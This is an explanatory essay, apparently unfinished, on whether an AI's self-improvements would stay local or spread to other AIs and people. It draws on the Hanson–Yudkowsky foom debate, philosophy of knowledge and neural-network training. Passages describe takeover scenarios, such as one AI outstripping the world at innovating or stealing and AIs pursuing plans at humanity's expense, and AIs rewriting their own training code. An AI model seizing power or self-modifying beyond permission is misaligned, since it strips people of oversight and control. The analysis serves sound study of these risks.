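# Whether one AI's improvements to itself would spread to other AIs and to humans

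## The question, and the kinds of improvement an AI can make

An AI that is good at designing AI systems could work on its own design. In the 1960s, the mathematician I. J. Good described the possibility of an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine makes a cleverer machine, which makes a cleverer one still. Much of the argument since then has been about how fast this would happen. A different question is whether the gains would stay with the AI that made them or spread to other AIs and to people. The economist Robin Hanson put that question to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in November 2008. He imagined a society like the present one, with one or more AIs and perhaps some uploads (human brains copied into software and run on computers), and asked: "why would innovations discovered by a single AI not spread soon to the others"? He also asked why an AI with unfriendly goals would use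 its innovations for war when it could use them for trade.

Hanson teaches at George Mason University and draws mainly on the study of economic growth. Yudkowsky founded the nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In late 2008, on a blog they both wrote for, they debated whether a generally intelligent AI could raise its own abilities very quickly, an event they called "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects the posts. By Hanson's account, they agreed on much, including that machine intelligence would more likely than not appear within a century and that its impact would have almost no precedent. They differed most over the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put that chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%. Yudkowsky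 remarked that most critics of the scenario objected to the word "fast", while Hanson objected to "local".

Hanson raised the question in the comments on Yudkowsky's *Surprised by Brains* (2008), a dialogue in which two observers who have never seen an intelligence argue about what early humans might do. The Skeptic asks why chimpanzees, which share 95% of their genome with these humans, would not trade ideas with them and keep up. The Believer replies that a chimpanzee could not offer enough in return to justify the effort of explaining an idea to it. In his first comment, Hanson instead argued that useful genes hardly cross between species, so when the ancestors of humans stumbled on better brains, the improvement could spread only as humans themselves spread. Human inventions, though, have spread through imitation and talk, which has limited how much the first inventor gains. He asked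 what barrier would stop later innovations from spreading the same way. Yudkowsky thought the answer was obvious, because the gains would come from rewriting the machinery of the mind, and humans could not adopt those changes. Hanson replied that this was the key point and that Yudkowsky had yet to argue for it.

### What hangs on the answer

If improvements stay where they are made, one AI or project can rapidly become much more capable than the others, which is called a local takeoff. Hanson doubts this will happen, but he gives one of the clearest descriptions of it in a passage from his book *The Age of Em*, reprinted in Luke Muehlhauser's *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (2016). In his scenario, a small team and its AI start with resources that are tiny on a world scale. They find one big innovation in AI software design, which helps them find several related ones,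 and within days to months the AI is better at innovating, or at stealing, than the rest of the world put together. Because everyone else is innovating too, including other AIs, this scenario requires a set of innovations that one team could find first and keep from the others for long enough.

If improvements spread, the result may be a global takeoff, in which the rise is just as fast but many AIs share in it by trading or copying what each discovers. Hanson thought history gave some grounds for expecting this. The form of life now on Earth seems to have wiped out every trace of its rivals, but the first farmers and the first industrialists gained a much smaller advantage over everyone else. He attributed the difference mainly to information leaking more easily, partly because people had come to share more standards.

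AIs could share improvements freely among themselves without any reaching human brains, so that many AIs advanced together while humans did not improve. For this reason, Yudkowsky has come to regard the number of AIs as secondary. He and Nate Soares discuss this in *Why did you tell a story with only one AI*, a page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their best guess is that one AI would pull ahead, but they allow that many companies might improve their AIs in lockstep. They write that it hardly matters to the people on the losing side whether one AI or a group of them carries out a plan at humanity's expense.

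In 2008, Yudkowsky had in mind a takeoff lasting weeks or hours. Few people now think an overnight takeoff is plausible, because experiments still take time, according to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*. But *Foom & Doom 1* still predicts a sharp, localized takeoff by a kind of AI that nobody has yet discovered. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance, and Daniel Kokotajlo more than 50%, to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that yields AIs more competent than any human expert. These estimates don't cover who would share the gains. But if a takeoff lasts months or years, competitors have time to copy improvements, so it matters a great deal how easily each kind spreads.

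### What a present-day AI consists of

The AI that Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about was mostly one that programmers would write by hand. The leading systems of today are neural networks. A neural network is a program that passes numbers through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a multiplier of its own, adds up the products and passes on a result. With inputs x₁ to xₙ, the output is

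f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b),

where f is a fixed, simple function. The multipliers w, together with the added constant b, are the network's weights, and a large model has many billions of them. In a language model the input is text turned into numbers, and the output is a probability for each piece of text that might come next.

Nobody types in the weights. Training sets them. A training program gives the network an example, measures its error L, and works out for every weight whether a slight increase would make the error larger or smaller. It then moves each weight a little in the direction that helps:

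new w = old w − η × (∂L/∂w),

where η is the size of the step. After a vast number of such steps on a vast amount of text, the weights hold grammar, facts and some skill at programming, mixed together across the whole network.

A model's architecture is the fixed plan that sets how many layers it has, what feeds into what, and which operations its units carry out. Most leading models use an architecture called the transformer, in which a mechanism called attention picks out the parts of the input that are relevant to one another. Ordinary training changes the weights but not the architecture. Training a leading system can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so developers usually train one base model and make later versions by training it further. Two versions of the same base model therefore start with identical weights.

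A model by itself only turns input into output and keeps nothing from one use to the next. To make it an agent that can work through a long task, developers surround it with a harness of code, tools and instructions. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's weights and Σ is the harness, which the paper calls a scaffold and divides into instructions, memory, tools and control logic. An agent can improve itself by changing either half. Changes to θ are slower and more expensive, but they are more stable and affect the model's behaviour across many tasks. Changes to Σ are quick and easy to undo. Whatever the agent works out during a task belongs to neither half and is usually lost when the task ends unless something records it.

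### Where an improvement can sit

Yudkowsky made his own list in 2008, which Hanson and Yudkowsky record. He distinguished the process that builds a mind, the algorithms the mind thinks with (the "cognitive level"), its discoveries about how to discover, its ordinary knowledge, and the particular problems it works on. Present-day systems need a somewhat finer division, because weights, architecture and harness all contribute to the cognitive level.

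Imagine an AI, Alder, whose job is to find faults in computer programs. Birch, a rival company's AI with a different architecture and base model, does the same job, and so does a human programmer. Suppose Alder's owner keeps no secrets, so the only question is what would have to reach Birch or the programmer for them to benefit from Alder's improvements. They might acquire an improvement and from then on work better without Alder, or they might merely use what Alder produces, as someone who is bad at arithmetic uses a calculator. Yudkowsky's reply to Hanson was about acquiring improvements, but Hanson also asked about trade, which requires only use.

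Alder's first improvement is a fact. Alder proves that a common sorting routine gives wrong results on lists above a certain length, and its harness saves the four-page proof to memory because Alder would otherwise lose it by the next task. To learn the fact from Alder, Birch and the programmer each need the proof and either the skill to follow it, a program that can check it, or a reason to trust Alder. This is declarative knowledge, which can be sent in a message to any receiver that understands and believes it.

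Next Alder writes down a method: list every assumption a program makes about its input, devise a test that breaks each one, and start with the tests whose failure would do the most damage. Birch needs this text in its instructions and must already be able to carry out each step. If one step is to compare forty files at once, all forty must fit in Birch's input. The programmer also needs the text, along with some practice and a version of the file comparison that suits human memory. In Yudkowsky's terms this is metaknowledge, and his standard example was science.

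The third improvement is in the weights. Alder works through a million old cases, and a training program adjusts its weights towards the answers that proved right. Afterwards Alder notices suspicious code immediately, without a checklist in its instructions. The training has changed a very large number of multipliers, most of them by a tiny amount. Birch could use the new weights if they would have the same effect in its own network. Otherwise it would need training material, such as the million cases or a large stock of Alder's answers, and the computing power to train on it. A person cannot load weights, so the programmer would need either a set of examples and explanations small enough for a human to get through, or an account of what the altered weights respond to.

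Alder then rewrites its harness so that each job goes to five copies of the model, which search separately, and a sixth, which tries to refute whatever they report. To use this improvement, Birch needs the code, the tools it calls, and a model that can play every role and follow the copies' message format. The programmer can run the code as a tool, but acquiring the improvement would mean finding five colleagues and organising them the same way.

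An improvement can move from one of these places to another. Ren and colleagues define a skill as a reusable update that an agent makes to its own configuration and keeps. The agent may store it as an instruction, a memory entry, a tool, a piece of control logic or a change in the weights. Alder's checklist begins as text, but if Alder later trains on cases that it solved with the checklist, the skill becomes part of its weights. Copying the skill from the weights is a different task from copying the text.

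The fifth improvement is a better training algorithm, a rule for adjusting weights that reaches the same accuracy with half the computation. Researchers have long treated such rules as something a machine could improve, and Ren and colleagues cite work from 1991 that made the learning rule learnable. Alder's rule is twenty lines of code, and copying it into Birch's memory does not make Birch any better at finding faults. For Birch to benefit, its owner must retrain it with the new rule, which takes data, chips and time, and the rule must suit Birch's architecture. Alder also gains nothing until somebody retrains it or trains a successor. The programmer can read the rule and use it to train networks, but to learn faster themselves, they would need a corresponding change in how their brain alters its connections.

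Yudkowsky's example of a change of architecture applies well here. Someone asks an AI for a better algorithm for storing, associating and retrieving memories. This looks like any other programming problem, except that the AI itself runs on the old algorithm, so a good solution can replace part of the AI. In Alder's case, the solution is a network whose layers all write to and read from a common memory. Training fitted the old weights to the old architecture, so at least some of them will need to be trained again. Birch needs the specification, a rebuilt network and its own training run, which raises the question of whether the result is still Birch. For the programmer, the equivalent would be different wiring in the cortex. Improvements to the training algorithm and to the architecture are both design-level improvements because they change the machinery that learns and reasons, regardless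 of what it knows.

Last, Alder designs a chip that runs its network ten times as fast. To use it, Birch needs either the finished chips or the drawings and a factory that can follow them, plus software that lets its own network run on the new hardware. The programmer can rent time on such chips, but would need faster neurons to gain the speed himself or herself. Yudkowsky told Hanson that a human could not simply step in and use faster neurons or an improved cortical algorithm. Hardware also differs from everything else on the list because, as Yudkowsky noted during the debate, any number of parties can use one good design, whereas an AI that takes over computing power can stop others from using it. Even if Alder's drawings went to every chipmaker in the world, its owner's existing chips would still be running Alder.

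## Why being told something differs from being redesigned

Yudkowsky's reply to Hanson assumed that a mind can gain some improvements by hearing about them, and others only if somebody rebuilds part of it. Philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers had argued over much the same distinction for decades before 2008. They defined it fairly exactly, but also found cases that fall between the two.

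### Knowing that and knowing how

In the 1940s, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle drew the modern distinction between knowledge-that, which concerns statements that are true or false, and knowledge-how. Someone who knows that Turin is in northern Italy has knowledge-that, and someone who can swim has knowledge-how. Ryle attacked the view that knowledge-how is only a kind of knowledge-that, which he called the "intellectualist legend". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* recounts, he thought that merely telling a stupid player a set of truths would never make the player clever. He wrote that "truths can be imparted, procedures can only be inculcated," and inculcating takes time.

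One of Ryle's arguments, adapted from Lewis Carroll, applies to anything that reasons. A student understands an argument's premises and its conclusion, but does not see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. The student accepts this as another premise and still does not draw the conclusion. The teacher can go on adding such premises forever, but something in the student has to take the step from premises to conclusion, and another premise cannot do that. Ryle concluded that "Knowing a rule of inference is not possessing a bit of extra information".

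The textbook *What Is Cognitive Psychology?* describes how psychologists who explain thinking as a kind of computation stop a similar regress. They divide a complex operation into simpler ones, as sawing a board can be divided into pulling the arm back and pushing it forward. They keep dividing until they reach operations that a physical mechanism performs without further instructions. These operations, called primitives, together make up the system's functional architecture. Instructions are therefore useful to a receiver only if they ultimately break down into primitives that the receiver has.

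Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson disagree with Ryle, arguing that to know how to swim is to know, of some way of swimming, that it is a way to swim. The obvious difficulty is that a pupil may correctly believe an instructor who points at a swimmer and says, "You could swim like that too," yet still drown in deep water. Stanley and Williamson answer that the pupil grasps the right truth, but by observation rather than practically. Critics find the idea of a practical grasp obscure. Carlotta Pavese has tried to clarify it by comparing it to a computer program, which breaks a task into the smallest operations the system can execute. On her account, anyone who grasps a task practically is able to do it.

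This brings the two sides close together on what can spread. An intellectualist who accepts Pavese's account can allow, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, that testimony does not transfer every kind of propositional knowledge. Whichever side is right about the definition of knowledge, the pupil does not learn to swim just by hearing a true sentence.

Medical evidence also suggests that the brain handles facts and skills separately. A patient known as HM lost the ability to form new memories of facts and events after surgeons removed his hippocampus and nearby tissue to treat his epilepsy. He still got better, over ten trials, at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror. Many psychologists concluded that motor skill belongs to a separate "procedural" system. But somebody had to tell HM again what the task was before each trial, so he needed spoken instructions to start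 using even this simple skill.

### Statements and procedures in early AI

In the 1970s, AI researchers faced this distinction when choosing how to store knowledge in a program. Rapaport's reading list, *Some References on the Procedural-Declarative Controversy* (2001), lists an essay by Ryle first and a 1975 paper by Terry Winograd second. Winograd had already compared the options in 1974 lectures on *SHRDLU*, his program for conversing about toy blocks, and on knowledge representation.

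One option was to use logic, storing "Fido is a dog" and "every dog has an owner" as separate statements that a general proof procedure combines to answer whether anybody owns Fido. Each statement holds regardless of what else is in the system, so a programmer can add new ones without much worry. But this approach was slow because the proof procedure had to consider every statement that might fit. According to Winograd, doubling the number of facts squared the running time, and existing systems could usually handle fewer than a hundred facts.

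The other option was to put the knowledge into the steps of a program. Such a program ran fast because the programmer had decided in advance what it would do at each point, but changing one subroutine could disrupt others that relied on it. In *Artificial Intelligence, Language, and the Study of Knowledge*, Goldstein and Papert leaned towards procedures, holding that intelligence depends more on using large amounts of diverse knowledge procedurally than on a few general principles.

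The same piece of knowledge can take either form. Winograd gave the example of blocks in a pile. In logic, one can write

On(x, z) and On(z, y) → On(x, y).

In Planner, a programming language that tried to combine the two approaches, this logical statement becomes an instruction: to establish that x is on y, find some z such that x is on z and z is on y. "Declarative" therefore describes how a system represents knowledge, whatever the knowledge is about. Any system with a suitable proof procedure can use the logical statement, but only a system that runs Planner can use the instruction.

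John Anderson's theory of the human mind, ACT-R, is a cognitive architecture, which *The subjective meaning of cognitive architecture* (Varma, 2014) defines as a psychologically plausible formalism for expressing computational models of cognition. ACT-R includes both forms, with a declarative memory for facts, such as "7 + 5 = 12", and a procedural memory for production rules. A production rule specifies an action to take when a certain pattern is present in short-term memory. A beginner who has just heard how to add columns of figures keeps retrieving the instructions from declarative memory and working out what to do next. With practice, these steps merge into new production rules that don't need the retrieval. The learner gets faster, but may by then be unable to state the rules, because in ACT-R people can't directly observe their own production rules.

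### What a change of belief cannot alter

ACT-R shows how a statement can turn into a skill, but both memories depend on machinery that retrieves, matches and merges. In *Computation and cognition* (1980), the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn proposed a way to tell that machinery from what runs on it. He calls a function "cognitively impenetrable" if goals, beliefs, inferences and tacit knowledge cannot influence it, and he requires a mind's functional architecture, meaning its fixed capacities, to meet this condition.

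Illusions illustrate the idea. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* presents alongside Pylyshyn's criterion, two lines of the same length have arrowheads pointing in opposite directions. One line looks longer, even to someone who has just measured both. Harnad (2000), in a message to a student about Pylyshyn, gives the example of the moon, which looks bigger near the horizon even to people who know it isn't. He contrasts this with the Monty Hall puzzle, a probability problem that most people get wrong at first. A good explanation changes their answer, although it may take a while.

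A regular pattern in a system's behaviour does not by itself show whether the pattern comes from the system's design or from the information it has been given. In *What is Cognitive Science?*, Pylyshyn imagines a mysterious box that gives off electrical pulses. A double pulse nearly always comes before a single one, except after one particular signal, when the order reverses. This order comes from English spelling, not from the wiring. The box sends English words in Morse code, where a double pulse is I, a single pulse is E and the special signal is C, so the pattern is the rule "i before e except after c". If someone gives the box German words to send, the pattern disappears without any change to the wiring. By contrast, a pocket calculator's answers are sometimes wrong in the last digit because its registers hold only so many digits, and no number that a user types in will make them hold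 more.

Pylyshyn thus explains what people do by what they know and what their capacities allow. In *Constraining Functional Architecture*, a chapter of his 1984 book, he accepts that growing up, illness and perhaps long, repetitive practice can alter the architecture that underlies these capacities. But he requires that such changes not be explained by the content of a new belief, as changes in behaviour are when people find something out.

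He also points out that a person can emulate any other architecture by following its steps, using paper as extra memory. Someone who learns the design and weights of a neural network could in principle run it by hand. At ten seconds per multiplication, processing one input would take nearly four months without sleep for a network with a million weights, and more than three hundred years for one with a billion. The person would get the network's outputs but would still have the same brain.

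Other researchers dispute which functions are fixed machinery. Stokes and Bergeron, in *Modular architectures and informational encapsulation*, argue that beliefs sometimes alter perception. If so, beliefs can change some functions that looked fixed, but this is no objection to using the test.

A message to a present-day language model affects what the model computes on that occasion, but it does not change the weights or the plan of the layers. As long as nobody trains the model, the test therefore counts all its weights as machinery, which may seem odd for those that hold its knowledge of grammar or French history. Engineers use "architecture" for the plan alone and treat what the weights hold as content. So a model can have a great deal of content that no message can change, although a message can tell the model to ignore some of it.

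### Bayes' rule as a sentence and as a habit

This difference came up between Hanson and Yudkowsky in December 2008, in the comments under Hanson's post *Shared AI Wins*. Hanson had argued that an AI would need a lot of good content as well as a good design. Yudkowsky asked whether a human baby was a case of raw data going into the right architecture. Hanson answered that a baby also inherits a lot of information about which patterns to expect and attend to. Yudkowsky said he pictured an AI in much the same way, with less built in at the start, but that nobody could leave out Bayes' rule or modus ponens (the step from "p" and "if p then q" to "q"). Hanson replied that babies clearly do leave them out.

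Bayes' rule says how far a piece of evidence E should change one's confidence in a hypothesis H:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

Suppose Birch, the rival company's AI from the earlier example, thinks there is a 20% chance that a program contains a fault. A test fails 90% of the time if the fault is there and 30% of the time if it is not. The test fails. The chance of a failure was 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.42, so Birch's confidence that the fault is there should rise to (0.9 × 0.2) / 0.42, or about 43%.

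A system could store this formula and recite it on request, yet go on behaving as if the chance were 20%. Another could move from 20% to about 43% without containing the formula, because that is how its parts respond to evidence. Yudkowsky told Hanson that he meant a mind that actually updates, not one with "a little declarative representation" of the rule. This was why he had described such things as "encoded procedurally". Carroll's student shows why he needed the distinction. The student fails to apply a rule that is essentially modus ponens, and the teacher cannot fix this by adding the rule as another premise.

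Hanson's last reply was that babies do encode some implications of Bayes' rule, approximately, and miss many others. This seems fair, and it means that a mind can have part of such a rule. Being told the rule can also fill some of the gaps. An adult who learns the formula can work out the 43% on paper and will do better when they remember to use it, but their quick judgements may not improve at all.

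Hanson also explained that by "info" he meant any content within an architecture that helps a mind focus its attention well, not only direct facts such as the capital of France. Neither man therefore disputed that plain facts can spread from one mind to another. Habits of attention and expectation are harder cases, because they are content in Hanson's sense, but a receiver does not acquire them just by believing a description of them.

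### Two questions to ask of an improvement

These distinctions combine into a test with two questions. Can the sender write the improvement in a message? And can the receiver gain it by understanding and believing that message, or must its machinery change? Declarative knowledge can be written in a message, and the receiver only has to believe it. The answer to the second question depends on the receiver, because the same message may be enough for one and useless to another.

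A fact is easy to pass on. Once Birch has followed Alder's proof that a common sorting routine fails on long lists, it will avoid the routine in new programs and look for it in old ones, without anybody telling it to. Pylyshyn regards this as typical of behaviour that depends on beliefs. A change to one premise can affect almost any part of the system's behaviour, in ways that make sense given what it now believes.

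A method of multiplication also goes into a message. To multiply 97 by 96, note that they fall short of 100 by 3 and by 4. Subtract 4 from 97 to get 93, multiply 3 by 4 to get 12, and write the two results side by side: 9312. It works because

(100 − a)(100 − b) = 100 × (100 − a − b) + ab.

Anyone who can subtract and multiply small numbers can use the method a minute after reading about it. Intellectualists have cases like this in mind when they point out that people do learn to do things from manuals. Computers usually multiply by a different method that works in binary. Its steps are just as easy to write down, and a person could follow them, but they suit operations that a computer performs directly and a person does not, so the person would take longer than with the method taught in school.

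A memory technique takes practice as well as belief. In one old technique, a person pictures a familiar building, imagines each item on a list in a different room, and recalls the list by mentally walking through the building. A paragraph can describe this completely, but a reader who believes every word will still be clumsy at it until they practise. Practice is the only change the reader's brain needs, because the technique uses the good memory for places that people already have. A receiver without that memory could learn from the paragraph how other minds remember things, but could not use the technique. Whether or not Birch had that memory, it would have no reason to use the technique if its harness could save the list to a file.

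Improvements to learning itself are different. A well-known patch to the training rule described earlier, called momentum, replaces the latest slope of the error, ∂L/∂w, with a running total v:

new v = β × old v + ∂L/∂w

new w = old w − η × new v.

If β is 0.9 and the slope stays the same from one example to the next, v builds up to ten times the slope, so each step eventually moves the weight ten times as far. If the slope keeps changing sign, the contributions largely cancel. The whole improvement fits in two lines, which Birch can understand perfectly. But as with Alder's training algorithm, reading them only gives Birch information about a better way to learn. It does not make Birch learn any faster, because Birch cannot edit the code that adjusts its weights, which is in its owner's training program.

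Being able to write something down is not enough to make it declarative knowledge. A billion weights at two bytes each make a two-gigabyte file, which anyone can send. The file can be read as a list of a billion true statements, such as "weight number 40,000,000 is 0.0173", but Birch could believe them all and be no better at finding faults. The file becomes useful when someone loads it into a network of the right shape, and it then works whether or not the network has any beliefs about it.

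The last case is a larger working memory, the store that holds whatever a mind is using at the moment. People can keep only a handful of unrelated items in it, and telling them that twelve would be better doesn't let them hold twelve. Paper, or a notes file in an AI's harness, can hold the extra items. For many tasks that is nearly as good as a larger working memory, but it helps less when all the items have to be in mind at once.

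### When the sender cannot write the message

Unlike in the cases above, the sender often cannot put what it knows into a message. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge, and wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that we can know more than we can tell. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the example of people catching balls. Their eyes jump ahead of the ball during its flight, but they believe they are following it the whole way. If a beginner asked them how they did it, they would sincerely give a wrong answer.

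The sociologist Harry Collins found something similar among physicists. In the early 1970s, he interviewed people who were trying to copy a new kind of gas laser, the TEA laser. He reported in 1974 that none of the laboratories he studied had built a working one from published articles alone. Those that succeeded had been in touch with people who already had one running, through visits, telephone calls or a move of staff. One reason, he later explained, was that the wires between a capacitor and the electrodes had to be short, and at first even the successful builders did not realise that this mattered. Some had kept the wires short by following the layout of an earlier machine, and their written descriptions left the point out.

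Collins's physicists needed contact with a working example and with the people who ran it, not new brains. So when an improvement can't be written down, the receiver doesn't necessarily have to be redesigned. It may also become possible to write the improvement down later. Once somebody understood why the length of the wires mattered, they could explain it in a sentence that any builder could read. An outsider may also be able to describe what the expert cannot, as when researchers use cameras to record where a catcher's eyes go. But a catcher does not improve much by believing their report, so whether someone can write an improvement down is a separate question from whether believing the description is enough to gain it.

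Alder's learned ability to spot suspicious code is tacit in this sense, since Alder may be no better than a ball player at saying what it responds to. But Alder's owner can copy the weights exactly without anyone, including Alder, understanding them, whereas nobody can copy the relevant part of a laser builder's brain.

### Brains that change and programs that are data

One objection is that teaching is itself a kind of redesign, since all learning physically alters the brain, sometimes a good deal. In a 2010 study, Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues scanned the brains of adults in Brazil and Portugal, including some who had never learned to read and some who had learned only as adults. Better readers showed stronger responses to written words in a particular part of the left visual cortex, even if they had learned as adults. If schooling can do this, it seems odd to say that telling people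 things doesn't change how their brains work.

Pylyshyn would answer that the test concerns how a change comes about. An adult can learn from one sentence that letters stand for sounds, but the change in the visual cortex comes from months of looking at letters, and no belief about the visual cortex produces it. *Constraining Functional Architecture* allows that practice may create new primitive operations, much as a compiler turns part of a program into an efficient subroutine. Still, the objection shows that a sharp division between what telling can change and what is fixed leaves out a large middle group of changes, which teaching produces slowly through exercises.

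Practice also tends to have narrower effects than a change of design. Giyoo Hatano and Keiko Osawa reported in 1983 on Japanese experts who did sums by picturing an abacus. They could repeat about fifteen digits forwards or backwards, roughly twice what most people manage, but did no better than anyone else with letters of the alphabet or the names of fruit. They had learned a very good way to remember digits, but their working memory was otherwise ordinary. A general increase in working memory would also have helped them remember letters and the names of fruit.

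The other objection is harder to answer, at least for AIs. A computer keeps its programs in the same memory as its data, so one program can read and rewrite another. The division between programs and data is partly a matter of taste. Winograd describes a formalism by Carl Hewitt in which everything counts as a procedure, including the number 3. If Birch has permission to edit its own training program, then the two lines that describe momentum are nearly as useful to it as a fact would be. Birch reads them, concludes that they are an improvement and installs them, although the message is the same as before and only the write permissions have changed.

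For software, then, the second question is largely about access. An AI may be allowed to rewrite its instructions and tools but not its weights, and its owner can extend or withdraw that permission without changing how the AI thinks. Humans are different because no one can edit a brain's learning rule. If Yudkowsky's contrast between telling and redesigning is to hold between AIs as well, he needs a further reason why an AI that could edit itself could not use what another AI had found.

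Being told something and being redesigned differ in two ways even when access is complete. First, a patch has to fit the system that receives it. "This sorting routine fails on long lists" is true in any system, but a patch refers to particular parts, so Winograd's warning about subroutines applies: a change that helps one program may break another that is organised differently. Second, a bad patch can be harder to recover from than a false statement. If Birch accepts a false statement, it can still use its old powers of reasoning to notice the error. If it installs a bad change to those powers, the change may also damage whatever Birch would use to notice the error, and Birch would then need an old copy of itself, or someone else, to fix it.

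## The argument that self-improvements stay where they are made, and Hanson's objections

Two AIs that can edit their own code could in principle install each other's improvements, as long as the improvements fit. Yudkowsky thought they usually wouldn't fit, because different projects build their AIs so differently. He argued this most fully in *Permitted Possibilities and Locality*, a post from 3 December 2008 that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint.

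The post argues against a scenario that Yudkowsky attributed to Hanson, though Yudkowsky warned that he might have misunderstood him. In this scenario, many AIs are each at least as good as a human in their own speciality, but none is more competent than a human overall. They trade knowledge and skills, and the economy as a whole improves itself faster and faster, although no single AI could do so alone.

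Yudkowsky doubted that such specialists could exist. He compared a mind to an economy whose specialised parts pass their work along production lines. An AI that matched humans at biology research and could do nothing else would be like a world economy that could make toasters but not dishwashers or light bulbs. If he was right, any AI capable enough to matter would be a generalist, with less need to buy skills from others. But it might still gain from buying them, so he also had to show that AIs would find it hard to trade. That part of his argument runs roughly as follows:

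1. AI projects use very different designs.
2. Even AIs with the same design, if they learn separately, store what they learn in different forms.
3. An AI will therefore usually find it easier to learn something from data than to import what another AI has learned.
4. The same sort of barrier prevents AIs from trading changes to their code.
5. General algorithms can cross this barrier, but only to AIs that understand AI theory, and a takeoff would probably start before there were many of those.
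6. An AI's improvements, and the further improvements they lead to, therefore stay with that AI.

### Separate learners and the apple

As evidence that AI designs were diverse, Yudkowsky pointed to the state of the field in 2008. He had been to conferences on artificial general intelligence (AI that could do any mental task a person can) and found it very hard to imagine any two of the proposed systems exchanging what they had learned. Nobody sold a standard database of learned content that a programmer could plug into a new system. Chess programmers could get databases of past games, but these were raw data that each program had to learn from separately. He admitted that this might change, but said it was up to others to make that case.

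To show that a shared design would not be enough, he imagined two AIs that each see an apple for the first time. Each forms its own concept of the apple and builds further ideas on it. He argued that their thoughts are then effectively in different languages, even if they run the same source code.

Suppose that an apple produces high values in units 12 and 507 of one neural network, and in units 88 and 301 of another with the same architecture. The first network has also learned that apples float, and it stores this lesson in the weights that lead out of units 12 and 507. Copying those weights into the same positions in the second network would attach the lesson to whatever units 12 and 507 respond to there, which might be the colour blue. The source code determines how each network learns, but where a network stores a lesson depends on its random starting weights and the order in which it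 saw its examples.

Yudkowsky also suggested a remedy. If both AIs look at the same apple at the same time, they can match one concept to the other, and by repeating this they can build up a common language. How much work that takes depends on how regular the differences are. If there is no pattern, they need a new example for every concept. But suppose each AI represents a thing by a list of d numbers, and the second AI's list b is always the same linear function of the first AI's list a:

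b = Ma,

where M is a fixed table of multipliers. Then showing both AIs d sufficiently varied things is enough to work out M, and M translates everything else. The apple example shows that somebody has to do some translating, but it doesn't show whether the job is large or small.

It also applies only to raw content, meaning the stored form of what an AI has learned. No two people store the concept of an apple in the same brain cells, but one can still tell the other that apples float. Yudkowsky thought his conference designs would struggle even with this, and that just setting up a language for exchanging facts would take immense work. That was reasonable when few AIs could read. Today's language models all use English and the main programming languages, so Alder could send Birch its proof about the sorting routine. Differences in how the two AIs store what they learn are still a problem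 for things Alder can't put into words, such as its knack for spotting suspicious code.

For these, Yudkowsky expected developers to share data and let each AI do its own learning, especially as computing became cheaper. This was a plausible description of how developers would behave, but it doesn't show that the learning stays in one place. If Alder's owner releases the million cases that Alder trained on, Birch can acquire much the same knack by training on them. The improvement has still spread, through the data. It stays local only if Alder's owner keeps the data private or Birch's owner can't afford the training.

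Yudkowsky allowed two exceptions. Designers might build a family of AIs from the same code so that they could trade content, and he thought translation difficulties were unlikely to stop superintelligences from sharing in the long run. Before then, he expected a "hump" where growing sophistication would make sharing harder, and he wasn't sure that AIs would get over it before a takeoff began.

### From learned content to code

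Yudkowsky then extended the argument to changes in an AI's own code, writing that it was much easier to modify your own source code than to sell the modification to a friend who runs on different code. This is true, but the barrier differs from the one for learned content, which is hard to move because training leaves it in an arbitrary form that few can read. Programmers write code in languages that other programmers know, usually with some idea of what each part is for.

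As a result, a change to code can be shared with another program either as a literal edit or as a description of what the edit does. A literal edit, such as "replace line 4,012 with these three lines", works only in a program with the same line 4,012. A description can apply to very different programs. For example, networks that have almost nothing else in common can use the momentum rule from the previous section, because their training programs all calculate the slope of the error. Two systems with incompatible code can therefore still share the part that an improvement concerns.

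Yudkowsky partly accepted this. He thought that a major insight, such as a new general algorithm for a task that many minds perform, might be well worth selling, but he noted that only a few algorithms had ever come into general use in AI. He also argued that a mind could buy such an insight only if it understood what the algorithm was for and how to build it in, and that such a mind could do its own AI theory. He expected takeoff to start earlier, with a less sophisticated AI, so that one AI would already be far ahead of the rest by the time many were capable of trading algorithms.

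This overlooks the people who work on the other AIs. Birch doesn't need to understand Alder's algorithm if Birch's programmers do, since they can read about it and rewrite Birch accordingly. Yudkowsky's own summary of Hanson's scenario includes the AIs' human owners as participants. Programmers could therefore carry algorithms between AIs during the period when Yudkowsky thought trade would be impossible. They might be too slow to keep up with a takeoff that lasted hours or weeks, but then the takeoff's speed would keep the improvements local, whether or not the AIs' designs were compatible.

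Another part of the post suggests a better defence. The path Yudkowsky feared most begins with programmers who understand only partly, or not at all, why their methods work. They build a mind that is less intelligent than they are and does cruder work, but much faster, until it reaches "k > 1". He borrowed k from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of further fissions each fission causes. A chain reaction dies away when k is 0.9994 and grows when k is 1.0006. In an AI, k is the number of further improvements each improvement makes possible.

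An AI like this might improve itself through millions of small trials, keeping whatever worked. Many of the changes would suit only its own code, and there might be no general idea behind them to describe. They would be much like learned content, so the step from content to code holds for them. It is less clear whether such changes would add up to a takeoff. Yudkowsky thought that Eurisko, a program Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s, might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI yet built. It changed its own rules of thumb and made some striking discoveries, but then stopped making progress.

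Even if every improvement stays where it is made, an AI will pull ahead only if its own improvements account for much of its progress. If Alder and Birch both get most of their gains from published research, the few that each keeps to itself will matter less. Yudkowsky also considered this case, and later told Hanson that it was much easier to argue that AIs wouldn't zoom ahead of each other than that they wouldn't collectively zoom ahead of humans.

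### Standards

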